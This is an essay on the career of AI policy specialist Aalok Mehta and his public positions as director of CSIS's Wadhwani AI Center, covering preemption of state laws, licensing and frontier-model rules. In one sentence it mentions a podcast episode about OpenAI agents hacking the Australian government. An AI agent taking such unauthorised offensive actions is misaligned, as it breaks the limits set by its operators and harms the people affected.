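# Aalok Mehta: career in government, OpenAI, Google and CSIS, and public views on AI policy

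## From journalism and government to OpenAI and Google

Aalok Mehta is a technology policy specialist in Washington, D.C. Since November 2025 he has directed the Wadhwani AI Center, the AI policy programme of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan policy research institute. He began as a technology journalist, then worked for the US government at the Federal Communications Commission, in two White House offices and on the staff of the House of Representatives. OpenAI later hired him to lead its US policy work. He then advised SeedAI, an AI policy nonprofit, and worked on AI governance at Google.

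This outline follows CSIS's biography of Mehta, which gives no dates for any of his earlier jobs. Government documents and fellowship announcements show which job he held in February 2017, 2019, June 2021, 2023 and January 2025. Between those dates, the order of his jobs is based on the order in which CSIS lists them.

### Education and journalism

According to the CSIS (2025) announcement of his appointment, Mehta has a BA in biochemistry from Rice University and an MA, a master's in public policy and a PhD from the University of Southern California. He wrote his dissertation on great-power competition between the United States and China in AI. CSIS does not give the year of the PhD, so it is unclear whether he finished it before entering government or while holding one of the jobs described below.

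Before turning to public policy, Mehta reported on technology for several Washington outlets, including National Geographic and the Washington Post. CSIS does not give the years or say whether he was on staff at either.

### The Federal Communications Commission

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates US communications networks, including the radio frequencies that mobile phones use. Carriers interfere with each other if they transmit on the same frequencies in the same place, so the agency grants exclusive licences and auctions many of the valuable ones. How it divides the spectrum also shapes the market, because a carrier with too little will struggle to compete with its larger rivals.

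According to CSIS, Mehta advised the agency's senior leadership on wireless and competition issues. The earliest dated record of him in government is the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau* (2017), a staff chart last updated on 22 February of that year, which lists him as Senior Policy Advisor. He appears alongside the bureau's chief of staff, chief economist and several legal advisers, outside its five specialised divisions. That fits CSIS's description of him as an adviser to senior leaders rather than someone who ran a programme.

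According to the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications* page, the bureau oversees nearly two million licences, conducts auctions, manages tower registration and produces a yearly report on competition in the mobile industry. A version of the page from January 2017, a month before the staff chart, says the agency had signed an agreement to streamline the installation of small cells, the low-power transmitters that carriers fix to poles and buildings for 5G networks. The agency was also trying to improve the data it used to find gaps in mobile coverage, and had accepted for filing a set of applications for an exchange between AT&T and T-Mobile. It is unknown which of these matters Mehta worked on.

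### Two White House offices

If CSIS's list is chronological, Mehta's next two employers were the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the National Economic Council, both part of the Executive Office of the President. OMB prepares the president's budget and supervises how agencies carry it out. Kuo (2026), in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop*, reported that David Joyce, chairing a congressional hearing, described OMB as central to most decisions in the executive branch. The National Economic Council advises the president on economic policy and coordinates agencies on questions that involve several of them.

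Broadband is a good example, since one agency may write the rules while others hand out the money. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) reported that Lisa Hone, a longtime FCC attorney, joined the council in June 2021 to steer the Biden administration's broadband expansion, and that her main task was to see that agencies properly spent the money Congress had already allocated. Her job shows what a technology specialist does on a staff of economic advisers, though Mehta held a different one.

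At the two White House offices, Mehta worked on broadband, 5G, autonomous vehicles and AI. CSIS says that he "managed policy strategy" for such technologies, but it does not say what he did at each office or name any policy that resulted. This is the least documented part of his time in government. CSIS lists his jobs starting with the latest and puts the White House offices between the House of Representatives and the FCC. If the list is strictly in order, he worked there at some time between February 2017 and 2019, during Donald Trump's first term. CSIS's wording also allows for an earlier period under Barack Obama.

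### The House Appropriations Committee

The record is firmer for Congress. Federal agencies can spend only what Congress allows, and Congress must renew its approval for much of their work every year. The House Appropriations Committee divides this task among subcommittees, each with its own bill. The committee's professional staff prepare members for hearings, where agency heads defend their budgets, and draft the bills that the committee amends and votes on in sessions called markups.

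The House Appropriations Committee's published hearing record (2019) lists Mehta as one of six staff members of the subcommittee on Financial Services and General Government, then chaired by Mike Quigley, an Illinois Democrat. The subcommittee's bill funds the Treasury, the federal courts, the District of Columbia, the Executive Office of the President and more than two dozen independent agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Services and General Government* (2021). The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Financial Services and General Government* page lists OMB among the offices under the subcommittee's jurisdiction. The 2019 volume includes hearings on both OMB and the FCC, so Mehta was by then helping to oversee one former employer and probably two.

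He was still there two years later. In *Chairman Quigley Statement at Full Committee Markup*, Quigley (2021) thanked six majority staff members by first name, including "Aalok", on 29 June 2021 for drafting that year's bill. Four of the other five names also match the 2019 list, so there is little doubt that Quigley meant Mehta.

CSIS says Mehta's portfolio covered technology, cybersecurity and financial regulators, but does not name them. The 2021 bill narrows the possibilities. It raised the budgets of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices and has become one of the main US regulators of technology companies, and of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the stock market. It also set aside $15 million for a new Office of the National Cyber Director to help coordinate federal cybersecurity policy. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, another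 financial regulator, was probably outside his portfolio, because the House usually funds it through its agriculture bill.

These sums are small compared with the whole bill, which came to $29 billion, $4.8 billion more than the year before. Nearly half of the total went to the tax authorities, and about one dollar in every 2,000 went to the new cyber office. A regulator's budget still determines how many investigators and technical experts it can employ, and so how much of its legal authority it can use. Appropriations bills can also include riders, clauses that bar an agency from using its money for certain purposes. Quigley said the 2021 bill removed several long-standing riders, including some that limited transparency in political spending.

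### OpenAI

Mehta moved to OpenAI after that markup and before the end of 2022. CSIS says he ran policy operations there during the launches of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a first group of users in early 2022 and widened access in stages. If Mehta was there from the start, he left the House within months of Quigley's thanks, but he may have arrived during a later stage.

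*2023 Eisenhower Fellows*, a booklet of short biographies from the Eisenhower Fellowships, has the fullest description of Mehta's job at OpenAI. It lists his title as "Lead, U.S. Public Policy". He handled relations with government, including lawmakers, and civil society groups in the United States while the company sought regulation for what the booklet calls a "powerful but potentially perilous new technology". OpenAI then had fewer than 400 employees and a product that had gained more than 100 million users within a few months.

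Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out what kind of regulation the company had in mind when he appeared in May 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. OpenAI published the written statement under Altman's name alone, and it is evidence of the company's position while Mehta led its US policy work, not of anything Mehta wrote. (OpenAI's online copy carries a submission date of 22 June, but the text is the one for the May hearing.)

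Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, called regulation of AI "essential" and made three proposals. The first was that companies should test the most powerful models before release, both internally and with outside help, and publish the results. To ensure this, he said, the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain capability level, along with incentives to comply.

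Under licensing, a company needs the government's permission before it can go ahead, while registration only requires it to tell the government what it is building. Altman asked Congress to consider combining the two, but his written proposals did not specify the threshold or which agency should be in charge.

People who work on AI policy usually call the systems he was describing frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two months before the hearing, was a frontier model in 2023 but has long since ceased to be one. This makes the category awkward to regulate, because a law needs a threshold that companies can check themselves against, but a threshold that covers only the best models of one year will also cover ordinary ones a few years later.

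Altman's second proposal partly addressed the difficulty. He wanted a process in which a broad range of experts would write and regularly update the safety standards, the testing and disclosure requirements and the methods of outside validation. Congress would then not have to pass a new law each time the technology changed. The drawback is that the people involved in the process would decide much of the substance of the law, and AI companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, would expect to take part. Third, Altman asked policymakers to consider how licensing could work globally and to examine the possibility of oversight by an intergovernmental body.

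Much of the rest of the testimony described what OpenAI was already doing voluntarily. It had spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before release. Outside specialists had tried to draw harmful output from the model, a practice called red teaming, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had made a preliminary assessment of whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. Altman reported that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for content that OpenAI's rules disallowed, but conceded that its models could still produce such content. The figure came from OpenAI's own documentation, and one argument for mandatory outside testing is that lawmakers otherwise have to take such figures on trust.

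In his testimony, Altman also explained why OpenAI launched products such as DALL-E 2 in stages. The company could not foresee every misuse, he wrote, so it released new models to gradually larger groups and learned from how people used them. It kept its most capable models on its own servers, where it could watch for violations of its rules against fraud, malware, high-volume political campaigning and other uses. He defended staged release on political grounds too, arguing that people and institutions need time to adjust to more capable AI and discuss it better once they have used it. Critics can answer that staged release makes the public part of the test. For someone in Mehta's position, it also meant that lawmakers were encountering the technology at the same time as their constituents; Altman told the senators that nobody had heard of ChatGPT six months earlier.

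OpenAI's requests to Washington have changed since then. By March 2025, when Mehta was no longer at the company, it was asking the White House for federal law to override (preempt) state AI laws, Axios (2025) reported from a memo on national AI strategy. This could be combined with the single federal licensing system OpenAI had requested earlier, but the emphasis was quite different. Chris Lehane, who spoke to Axios about the company's policy, suggested that the biggest risk might be missing out on the opportunity.

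### The Eisenhower fellowship

In a shorter passage on jobs, Altman testified that he expected AI to create some, change others and displace some workers in the near term. He said OpenAI was funding research into possible responses, such as modernised unemployment insurance and assistance for workers affected by AI. Mehta took up a closely related subject the same year as a fellow of Eisenhower Fellowships, which sends mid-career professionals abroad to study a question of their choice.

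Mehta was one of eleven members of Eisenhower Fellowships' 2023 class for the United States. He chose India and Sweden, where he intended to learn about what a short biographical note from the organisation called their "uniquely successful job-security and vocational training programs". The note includes no evidence of the programmes' success. Other fellows included the head of California's almond growers' association, who wanted to look at irrigation in Israel, and a California tribal affairs official, who planned to study reconciliation with Maori and Aboriginal peoples.

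CSIS says the trip took place but describes its subject a little differently, as social safety nets that can help a country manage shifts in employment due to technology. The two descriptions overlap, but a government short of money may have to choose between training workers for their next job and supporting those who have none. Neither organisation names the schemes Mehta looked at or reports his conclusions.

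### SeedAI and Google

Between the 2023 fellowship notice and the beginning of 2025, Mehta left OpenAI, became a senior adviser to SeedAI and joined Google. CSIS does not date these moves or say what he advised SeedAI about. Advisory roles can be part-time, so this one may have overlapped with his job at OpenAI or Google.

More is known about Mehta's work at Google, where his title was Responsible AI Policy Lead. CSIS says that he directed the development and analysis of policy on global AI governance, testing, evaluation and legislation. "Responsible AI" is the technology industry's usual name for efforts to make AI systems safe, fair and accountable. Testing and evaluation measure what a model can do and how it fails. Companies have to decide how much of this work to do before a release, how much of it to publish and how far to let outsiders check it. Altman had raised the same questions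 before the Senate in 2023. Mehta worked on them globally at Google, whereas his job title at OpenAI had included "U.S."

The first dated evidence of Mehta at Google is a Bush Center press release of 15 January, *2025 class of Presidential Leadership Scholars announced as program celebrates 10th anniversary* (2025), which lists him among 57 new scholars as "Lead, Responsible AI Policy, Google". The presidential centres of Lyndon B. Johnson, George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush run the programme together. Over several months, the scholars travel to each centre, study how the four presidents made decisions, and meet former presidents and members of their administrations.

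Few people in Mehta's class were policy specialists. His classmates included a paediatric dentist from South Dakota, a senior executive of 7-Eleven and the chief of staff to French Hill, a Republican congressman. The organisers chose people partly for their leadership potential and partly for a project each proposed to address a problem in their community, the country or the world. The Bush Center did not describe the individual projects, so Mehta's is not known. The programme began in Philadelphia on 29 January 2025. Google was his last employer before CSIS appointed him that November.

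## Appointment to CSIS and direction of the Wadhwani AI Center

Mehta took over the programme in November 2025, when it was two and a half years old. Its founding director, Gregory C. Allen, was known for his work on US efforts to keep advanced computer chips out of China. Allen was still at CSIS five months after Mehta arrived.

### The Center under Gregory Allen

CSIS was founded in 1962 and has more than 275 full-time staff, who work on defence and security, foreign policy, global development, and economic security and technology. General Joseph F. Dunford became its chief executive in 2026.

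CSIS hired Allen in April 2022, a year before the Wadhwani AI Center existed, to run a project on AI governance. According to CSIS (2022), he came from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a Defense Department office that worked to speed up the military's use of AI. His work there as director of strategy and policy included overseeing the department's AI strategy and developing ways to handle the ethics and governance of AI.

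CSIS launched the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies on 3 April 2023, with Allen as director (CSIS, 2023). It later shortened the name to the Wadhwani AI Center. Romesh Wadhwani, a CSIS trustee and Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had founded and led software and AI companies, committed $5 million to fund the Center. CSIS wanted it to help officials understand fast-changing technologies and their effects on US national security.

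Allen's best-known work was on export controls, the rules that restrict what companies may sell abroad. The most capable AI models need large numbers of specialised chips, so limiting China's supply is a way to slow its AI development. The Wire China ranked him among the most influential analysts in Washington on the subject in *Gregory Allen on the U.S.-China Tech Rivalry* (2023). A conference biography, SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*, lists two influential reports under his time as founding director. One, from 2022, is about cutting China off from advanced AI and predates the Center. The other, from 2024, is about the effects of export controls by US allies.

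The Center was also involved in the early debate in Congress over AI legislation. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, launched his "SAFE Innovation" initiative on AI at CSIS. He then held forums where senators heard from outside experts, and Allen submitted the *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen* to the one on national security. CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page also lists early work on semiconductor supply chains in the Indo-Pacific and on the G7 countries' plans for governing AI.

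### The change of director

Allen stopped being director some time between 1 May and 9 June 2025. CSIS's notice for an event on 1 May, *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), still listed him as director, and a colleague introduced him that day as the Center's "head and director". The notice for an event on 9 June, *Shield AI’s Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025), listed him as senior adviser. CSIS did not explain the change in either notice.

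CSIS then advertised for a new director, with applications due by 1 August. The advertisement, *Director*, offered a salary of $250,000 to $295,000 and called for at least 15 years of relevant experience, a technical understanding of AI, and time in industry as well as in government or academia. Mehta fitted the last requirement unusually well, because he had worked for two of the leading AI companies, Congress and the executive branch.

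Besides research, the new director would have to secure the Center's funding, maintain relations with its funders and meet regularly with senior company executives, members of the administration and congressional offices. The emphasis on fundraising makes sense, since the director's salary alone would use 5 to 6% of Wadhwani's original $5 million every year.

It is unclear who ran the Center over the summer and early autumn, but its work continued. On 30 July Allen, as senior adviser, interviewed the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, about the administration's AI plan. In October the Center published a report on Japan's approach to AI governance and an analysis of a new United Nations dialogue on the subject.

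CSIS announced Mehta's appointment on 4 November 2025. He joined its Economic Security and Technology Department, which includes the Center and also researches trade, energy, semiconductors and cybersecurity. Navin Girishankar, the department's president, said Mehta would "connect the dots across global markets, innovation, workforce, and national security". Mehta said he wanted to give policymakers "concrete tools" for responsible development and broad adoption of AI. CSIS did not mention Allen in the announcement.

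Allen remained more visible than Mehta for a while because he kept the Center's podcast. On 8 December 2025 he also interviewed S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, about the AI summit that India was to host in New Delhi the following February. The next day, a month into Mehta's directorship, the podcast carried Allen's argument against the White House's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China.

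On 16 April 2026, in an episode called *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, Allen announced that he was leaving CSIS and introduced Mehta as the new host. Mehta's first episode as host came out on 28 May. By then, about a year had passed since Allen gave up the directorship, and Mehta had been running the Center for more than half of that time. Allen has since founded Decision Tree Research, a firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies.

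### The AI Policy Podcast

CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* comes out roughly every two weeks and mixes interviews with discussion of recent news. Allen's first co-host was H. Andrew Schwartz, CSIS's chief communications officer, who died in 2025. Under Allen, CSIS said the podcast would cover regulation, innovation, national security and geopolitics. Under Mehta, the podcast's feed lists "economic impacts" instead of innovation.

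The change matches the agenda that CSIS announced for Mehta, but it is only one phrase in a blurb, and Allen had already devoted an episode to AI and jobs in October 2025. Mehta opened with Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump had postponed. Two weeks later he returned to the order, which Trump had by then issued, and discussed a draft federal framework for AI from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The same episode covered proposals for the government to acquire shares in American AI companies. By October Mehta was regularly presenting the news episodes with a colleague, Nicole Errera.

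### The announced agenda and the work since

CSIS gave Mehta three areas of work. The first was American competitiveness across the AI stack, which runs from data centres through frontier models to applications. The second was AI's effect on the economy, including helping workers who have to change jobs and teaching people to use AI. The third was responsible governance as international competition grows.

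The Center has given governance the most attention. On 30 January 2026 it held a conference on global AI policy ahead of the New Delhi summit, where speakers included the Indian and French ambassadors to the United States. In September, Christopher Collins and Mehta published a report on international efforts to govern AI and their implications for the coming US-China summit, a week before CSIS scholars gave their takeaways from Trump's White House meeting with Xi Jinping. Most of Mehta's own commentaries are also about governance, starting with one in December 2025 on state AI laws.

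One example of the Center's work on competitiveness is an event on 8 October 2026 with the writer Jasmine Sun about the backlash against data centres. The backlash matters for competitiveness because local opposition can delay even a well-funded data centre. Two weeks earlier, the podcast had covered how AI start-ups deal with regulation.

The Center's work on jobs is harder to find. In June 2026 Mehta interviewed Arun Gupta, who runs the NobleReach Foundation, a nonprofit that helps young technologists move between companies and government. They discussed the US Tech Force, a new federal recruitment scheme, and how AI is changing opportunities for people starting their careers. This is closer to the government's difficulty in hiring engineers than to what Mehta had gone abroad to study as an Eisenhower fellow, how to help people whose jobs disappear. CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page lists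 ten items between 24 September and 29 October 2026, and none has jobs or training in its title. However, the news episodes may have touched on these subjects, and five weeks is a short sample.

Three of those ten items are about military drones, which were not on the announced agenda. They come from the work of Kateryna Bondar, a fellow at the Center who studies the war in Ukraine. In spring 2026 she appeared on the podcast to discuss two of her reports, one on Russia's attempt to build its own drone industry and the other on its use of AI in military command. She argued that military AI has to be grown over time rather than simply built, and found that Russia had probably already used a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat. In the autumn she took part in an event and a podcast episode on the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. She also wrote a commentary with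 Lilly Min-Chen Lee on what China is learning from the drone war.

The best explanation is continuity, since the Center began as a national security programme and still lists defence among its main fields. CSIS's biography of Mehta shows no defence post, so the Center depends on Bondar and other colleagues for this subject. The drone work also shows that the announcement did not fully describe what Mehta directs. Chip exports do not appear in any of the ten titles, though they were a regular topic on the podcast as recently as March, when Allen was the host. They may well have come up in the discussion of the Trump-Xi summit.

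### Donors and independence

Mehta now comments publicly on two former employers, OpenAI and Google. Two podcast episodes in October 2026 had OpenAI in their titles, one about its agents hacking the Australian government and the other about its work in mathematics. Google, his previous employer, also gives money to CSIS.

CSIS lists Google among its corporate donors in the $100,000 to $249,999 band. Amazon, another large AI and data centre company, is in the top band of $250,000 and up, as are several arms manufacturers, including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and RTX. Google includes CSIS in a 2025 list of organisations that receive the most substantial contributions from its US government affairs and public policy team. Mehta worked on policy at Google for at least part of that year, but nothing in either list suggests that he was involved in the donations.

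These gifts went to CSIS as a whole, and the lists do not show whether any of the money reached the Center. The Center's link to Wadhwani is more direct. He made his fortune in technology, has led AI companies and paid for the Center's launch, and the Wadhwani Foundation is in the top band of CSIS's *Foundation and Nonprofit* donor list. For anyone worried about the influence of AI money on the Center, its founding gift is probably a better place to start than Google's.

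CSIS responds to such worries mainly through disclosure. It publishes a list of donors every year, and it says in *Financial Information* that it names the backers of specific projects on the relevant publication and event pages. The notice for Mehta's conversation with Gupta, for example, attributes the event to general support for CSIS. CSIS's *Our Donors* introduces a list of gifts of $5,000 or more in the year to 30 September 2025. That period ended five weeks before CSIS announced Mehta's appointment, so the list doesn't cover money raised during his time as director.

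CSIS also says, in *Ethics & Accountability*, that it does not lobby for any government, company or private interest and has strict conflict-of-interest policies for its staff. It is not clear how these policies apply to Mehta. Girishankar described him as an investor, among other things, without saying what he has invested in. Technology companies often pay their staff partly in shares, but when CSIS announced Mehta's appointment, it did not say whether he still had a stake in OpenAI or Google.

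CSIS was once much less open about its donors. *Heavy Hitters, Deep Pockets* (2014) reports that Schwartz, later Allen's co-host, when asked who they were, replied that CSIS did not provide such information as a matter of policy. CSIS has since named its donors in an annual list, although it gives ranges rather than exact amounts.

Disclosure does not satisfy every critic of think tanks. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a brief on the sector, warns that money from special interests can lead researchers to censor themselves and can filter out certain perspectives. A list of donors cannot rule this out, because it does not show what researchers chose not to write. The risk is greater for someone who must both raise funds and do research, as CSIS's advertisement for Mehta's post required. The brief is not about Mehta or the Center, and none of this is evidence that donors have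 influenced his work.

The Quincy Institute wants Congress to make policy nonprofits disclose corporate and government donors above $10,000. CSIS's disclosure threshold is stricter, at $5,000. The institute also asks journalists to report the conflicts of interest of the experts they quote. For Mehta, journalists can consult CSIS's *Aalok Mehta* page, which lists Google and OpenAI among his former employers.

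## Public arguments on AI policy since December 2025

Mehta published his first commentary as director on 12 December 2025, five weeks after CSIS announced his appointment. His most developed arguments since then concern whether the states or Congress should make the rules for AI, and how far the government can rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

### The order against state AI laws

On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered harmful to innovation. As Mehta explained in CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, the order created a task force solely to challenge such laws in court. It also took steps to withhold federal money, including broadband grants, from states with "onerous" AI laws, and called for Congress to pass a national law later.

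The dispute depends on the difference between preemption and a moratorium. Preemption replaces state rules with federal ones on the same subject. A moratorium stops states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a period, whether or not a federal law takes their place. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and a later attempt to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill also failed. The order relied on lawsuits and funding because a president cannot repeal state laws.

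Mehta supports preemption when it comes with a federal framework for regulating AI. He called it "a worthwhile goal" that could relieve companies of conflicting state rules. He opposed the order because it targeted state laws first and left the framework for later, which he saw as a moratorium with unsatisfying promises.

His first objection was that the order went against public opinion. He cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. Only 9% wanted the government to put speed first. He argued that overriding state laws without replacing them would deepen distrust of AI and slow its adoption while China was investing heavily in its own.

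The survey shows that people want rules, but not whether they want them from their state or from Washington. Mehta gave no evidence that a fight over state law would change how many people use AI. In the order, the administration had promised not to seek preemption of state laws on several subjects, including data centres and children's safety, which was one of the public concerns Mehta listed.

He also accused the administration of "false urgency". State legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and more than 100 became law, but he saw little evidence that state laws were significantly affecting the pace of AI development. He expected fragmentation to become a bigger problem without a federal standard, but did not think it needed an immediate response.

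Supporters of the order can answer that laws may burden a company long before they slow a whole industry. A developer that sells across the country has to track bills in dozens of legislatures, work out which ones apply and often build its product around the strictest. Mehta conceded part of this, writing that the patchwork of state privacy and data-breach laws is a significant burden on companies, especially small businesses and start-ups. He also noted that Congress had spent more than 20 years working on comprehensive privacy legislation, and concluded that states were right to doubt its promises on AI. But the same history can also support the opposite conclusion, because the patchwork will get harder to undo if Congress takes decades to act.

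The burden depends on the law. Mehta and Laura Caroli, a former senior fellow at the Center, later compared the main state bills on frontier models in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026. California's law, S.B. 53, was less than three months old when Mehta wrote his December commentary, and New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act that same month. There had been little time for any harm to show, so the lack of evidence meant less than Mehta implied.

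Events since then have mostly supported Mehta, at least on frontier models. The California and New York laws mainly require developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophic harm, and the leading companies already do much of this. California also uses a financial threshold to limit its law to the largest developers. The states' rules do differ. New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on severity, and Illinois has approved a bill requiring outside evaluation. But companies continued to announce much more capable models in the first half of 2026. None of this establishes how much the many other state laws, on subjects from deepfakes to housing decisions, cost smaller companies.

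Mehta's third objection was that the order was needlessly antagonistic towards the states. He quoted Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 description of a state as a "laboratory" that can try out policies without risk to the rest of the country, and thought the administration should learn from state lawmakers' efforts. He also considered the order legally shaky and expected court challenges that would waste federal and state resources.

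Finally, he argued that the order would weaken the United States abroad. American companies have an interest in consistent rules across countries for the same reason they want them across states. But he wrote that the government cannot credibly ask other countries to adopt a common approach when it has no positive vision of its own backed by legislation.

Mehta recommended delaying the order's plans and using what the states had learned to write a federal law that could pass, paired with preemption. He suggested starting with practices that already had wide support, such as model cards (documents describing a model's abilities and limits) and scaling frameworks (companies' statements of the precautions they will take as their models become more capable).

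### The New Delhi summit

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the latest in a series of international meetings that began with Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and included the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. Caroli and Mehta treated the New Delhi summit's name as one sign that safety had faded from official language. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

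They wrote that the international meetings had turned towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. However, names are weak evidence of policy, and their own comparison showed that safety and security were still central to the state bills and the European Union's rules for advanced models.

### Licensing and the June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. The White House then briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

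In 2023, when Mehta led its US policy work, OpenAI asked Congress to consider licensing. His own position in 2026 was more qualified. In an analysis that he and Caroli later quoted, he wrote that licensing or testing before release "can only be part of the story". He added that regulators would also need to monitor models after release, respond to incidents and adapt their enforcement as capabilities changed.

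The analogy with medicines shows why. A drug's formula stays the same after approval, but a developer can update an AI model or connect it to new tools, and users can find new uses for it. A CSIS piece of 18 May made a similar argument, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, *AI Licensing Comes Full Circle* (2026). The summary names no author, but the CSIS piece may be the analysis by Mehta that the joint report quotes.

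The executive order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump signed on 2 June left out licensing. Mehta gave Bloomberg an interview that day, which CSIS lists as "Mehta: Trump AI Order Replicates Existing AI Efforts". He explained his reasoning three days later in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, written for CSIS with Lauryn Williams, deputy director of its Strategic Technologies Program.

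The order had two main parts. One directed federal agencies to strengthen the defences of government systems and critical infrastructure, and asked the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The other created a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government would develop classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models the scheme should cover.

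Mehta and Williams doubted that the scheme would change much in practice. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models for national security risks before release. The order mostly extended this arrangement to more federal agencies, and companies could still decline. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) also reported that the order did not compel companies to share information about their latest models.

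Mehta and Williams also criticised the division of labour. The Treasury would lead the clearinghouse, while the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which have much of the government's technical expertise, would only be consulted. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had a role in deciding which models to cover. They took this as a sign that political judgement might outweigh technical knowledge.

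They also criticized the technology industry's influence. Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives present, but called off the signing at the last minute after he and his advisers had doubts and some executives objected. The early-access period then fell from 90 days in a leaked draft to 30 in the final version. Mehta and Williams thought the delay and the softer language supported the view that leading executives had "an astonishing sway" over the White House. That reading is plausible, though they also described the shorter period as a likely compromise between officials worried about security and others worried about harming innovation.

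The German Marshall Fund, another Washington think tank, was more positive. Its *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) called the order a "small but meaningful shift" because the White House now accepted that government could help promote security. Mehta and Williams partly agreed, calling the order a tentative step in the right direction. The two views differ mostly in emphasis, since the order could mark a change in the administration's thinking without changing what companies do.

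Their recommendation was less specific than Mehta's in December. They wanted the administration to listen to more of the public and consider regulation that better balanced demand for government leadership with the needs of innovation. Mehta again tied public trust to economic success, this time through AI companies' very high valuations, which depend on mass adoption.

Events soon complicated their claim that the administration had little appetite for regulation. On 12 June, a week after the commentary, the government issued a mandatory directive that used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Caroli and Mehta took the directive into account in their CSIS report. They described the administration's deregulatory stance as firm but limited, and said the limits appeared when a model crossed a threshold that voluntary arrangements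 had not anticipated.

According to CSIS, three outlets also cited Mehta that month: National Defense Magazine on China's military experiments with humanoid robots, France 24 on European wariness of the software company Palantir, and CNBC on where Anthropic was building data centres.

### State laws as a model for Congress

*Toward a Federal Framework* is the fullest answer to the question of what Congress should put in place of the state laws, which Mehta had left open in his December commentary. Caroli and Mehta compared six state bills with a proposal by Anthropic, voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

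They found four recurring requirements. A developer should write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the dangerous capabilities of its models and take measures to reduce the risks. The main disagreements were about scope. US bills generally define a catastrophe by a high threshold, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment, and it can apply its rules to a smaller model that officials think poses a systemic risk.

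Caroli and Mehta argued that the agreement arose because many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups took part in the American and European debates, not because the states were simply importing European rules. State bills also tended to lose their most controversial provisions before becoming law. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills Caroli and Mehta examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has that requirement.

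This history makes the recurring measures a realistic basis for federal law, but it provides little evidence about whether they would work. Caroli and Mehta acknowledged this, describing the measures as the minimum that the interested parties could accept. They cited a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the best company scored only 34% for risk management maturity.

Their main example was Mythos, which Anthropic chose not to release publicly. No authority could have forced that choice, and another company might have released the model. They wrote that only a binding law could guarantee such restraint, and that the case for one would probably get stronger as dangerous models became more common. This goes further than the model cards and scaling frameworks of Mehta's December commentary. But they did not propose a specific ban, and still mainly recommended building federal law on what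 the states had already passed. They also suggested that incident-reporting deadlines could depend on the severity of the harm, and that US lawmakers should consider a power like the EU's to designate smaller models.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of such a federal law, the Great American AI Act. Its rules for frontier models follow the same pattern as the state laws, and it would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Caroli and Mehta welcomed it as perhaps the clearest sign yet of agreement within the United States. The draft resembles the bargain Mehta asked for in December, which paired preemption with federal rules.

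If states are useful as laboratories, as Mehta argues, the bargain has a drawback. Preemption stops states from experimenting in the areas it covers, and Congress may be slow to update a federal law that turns out to be too weak. A three-year limit would reduce that risk, because states could legislate again if Congress did not renew the ban. It would also give companies less long-term certainty, which is much of what they want from preemption.

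### The containment failures of summer 2026

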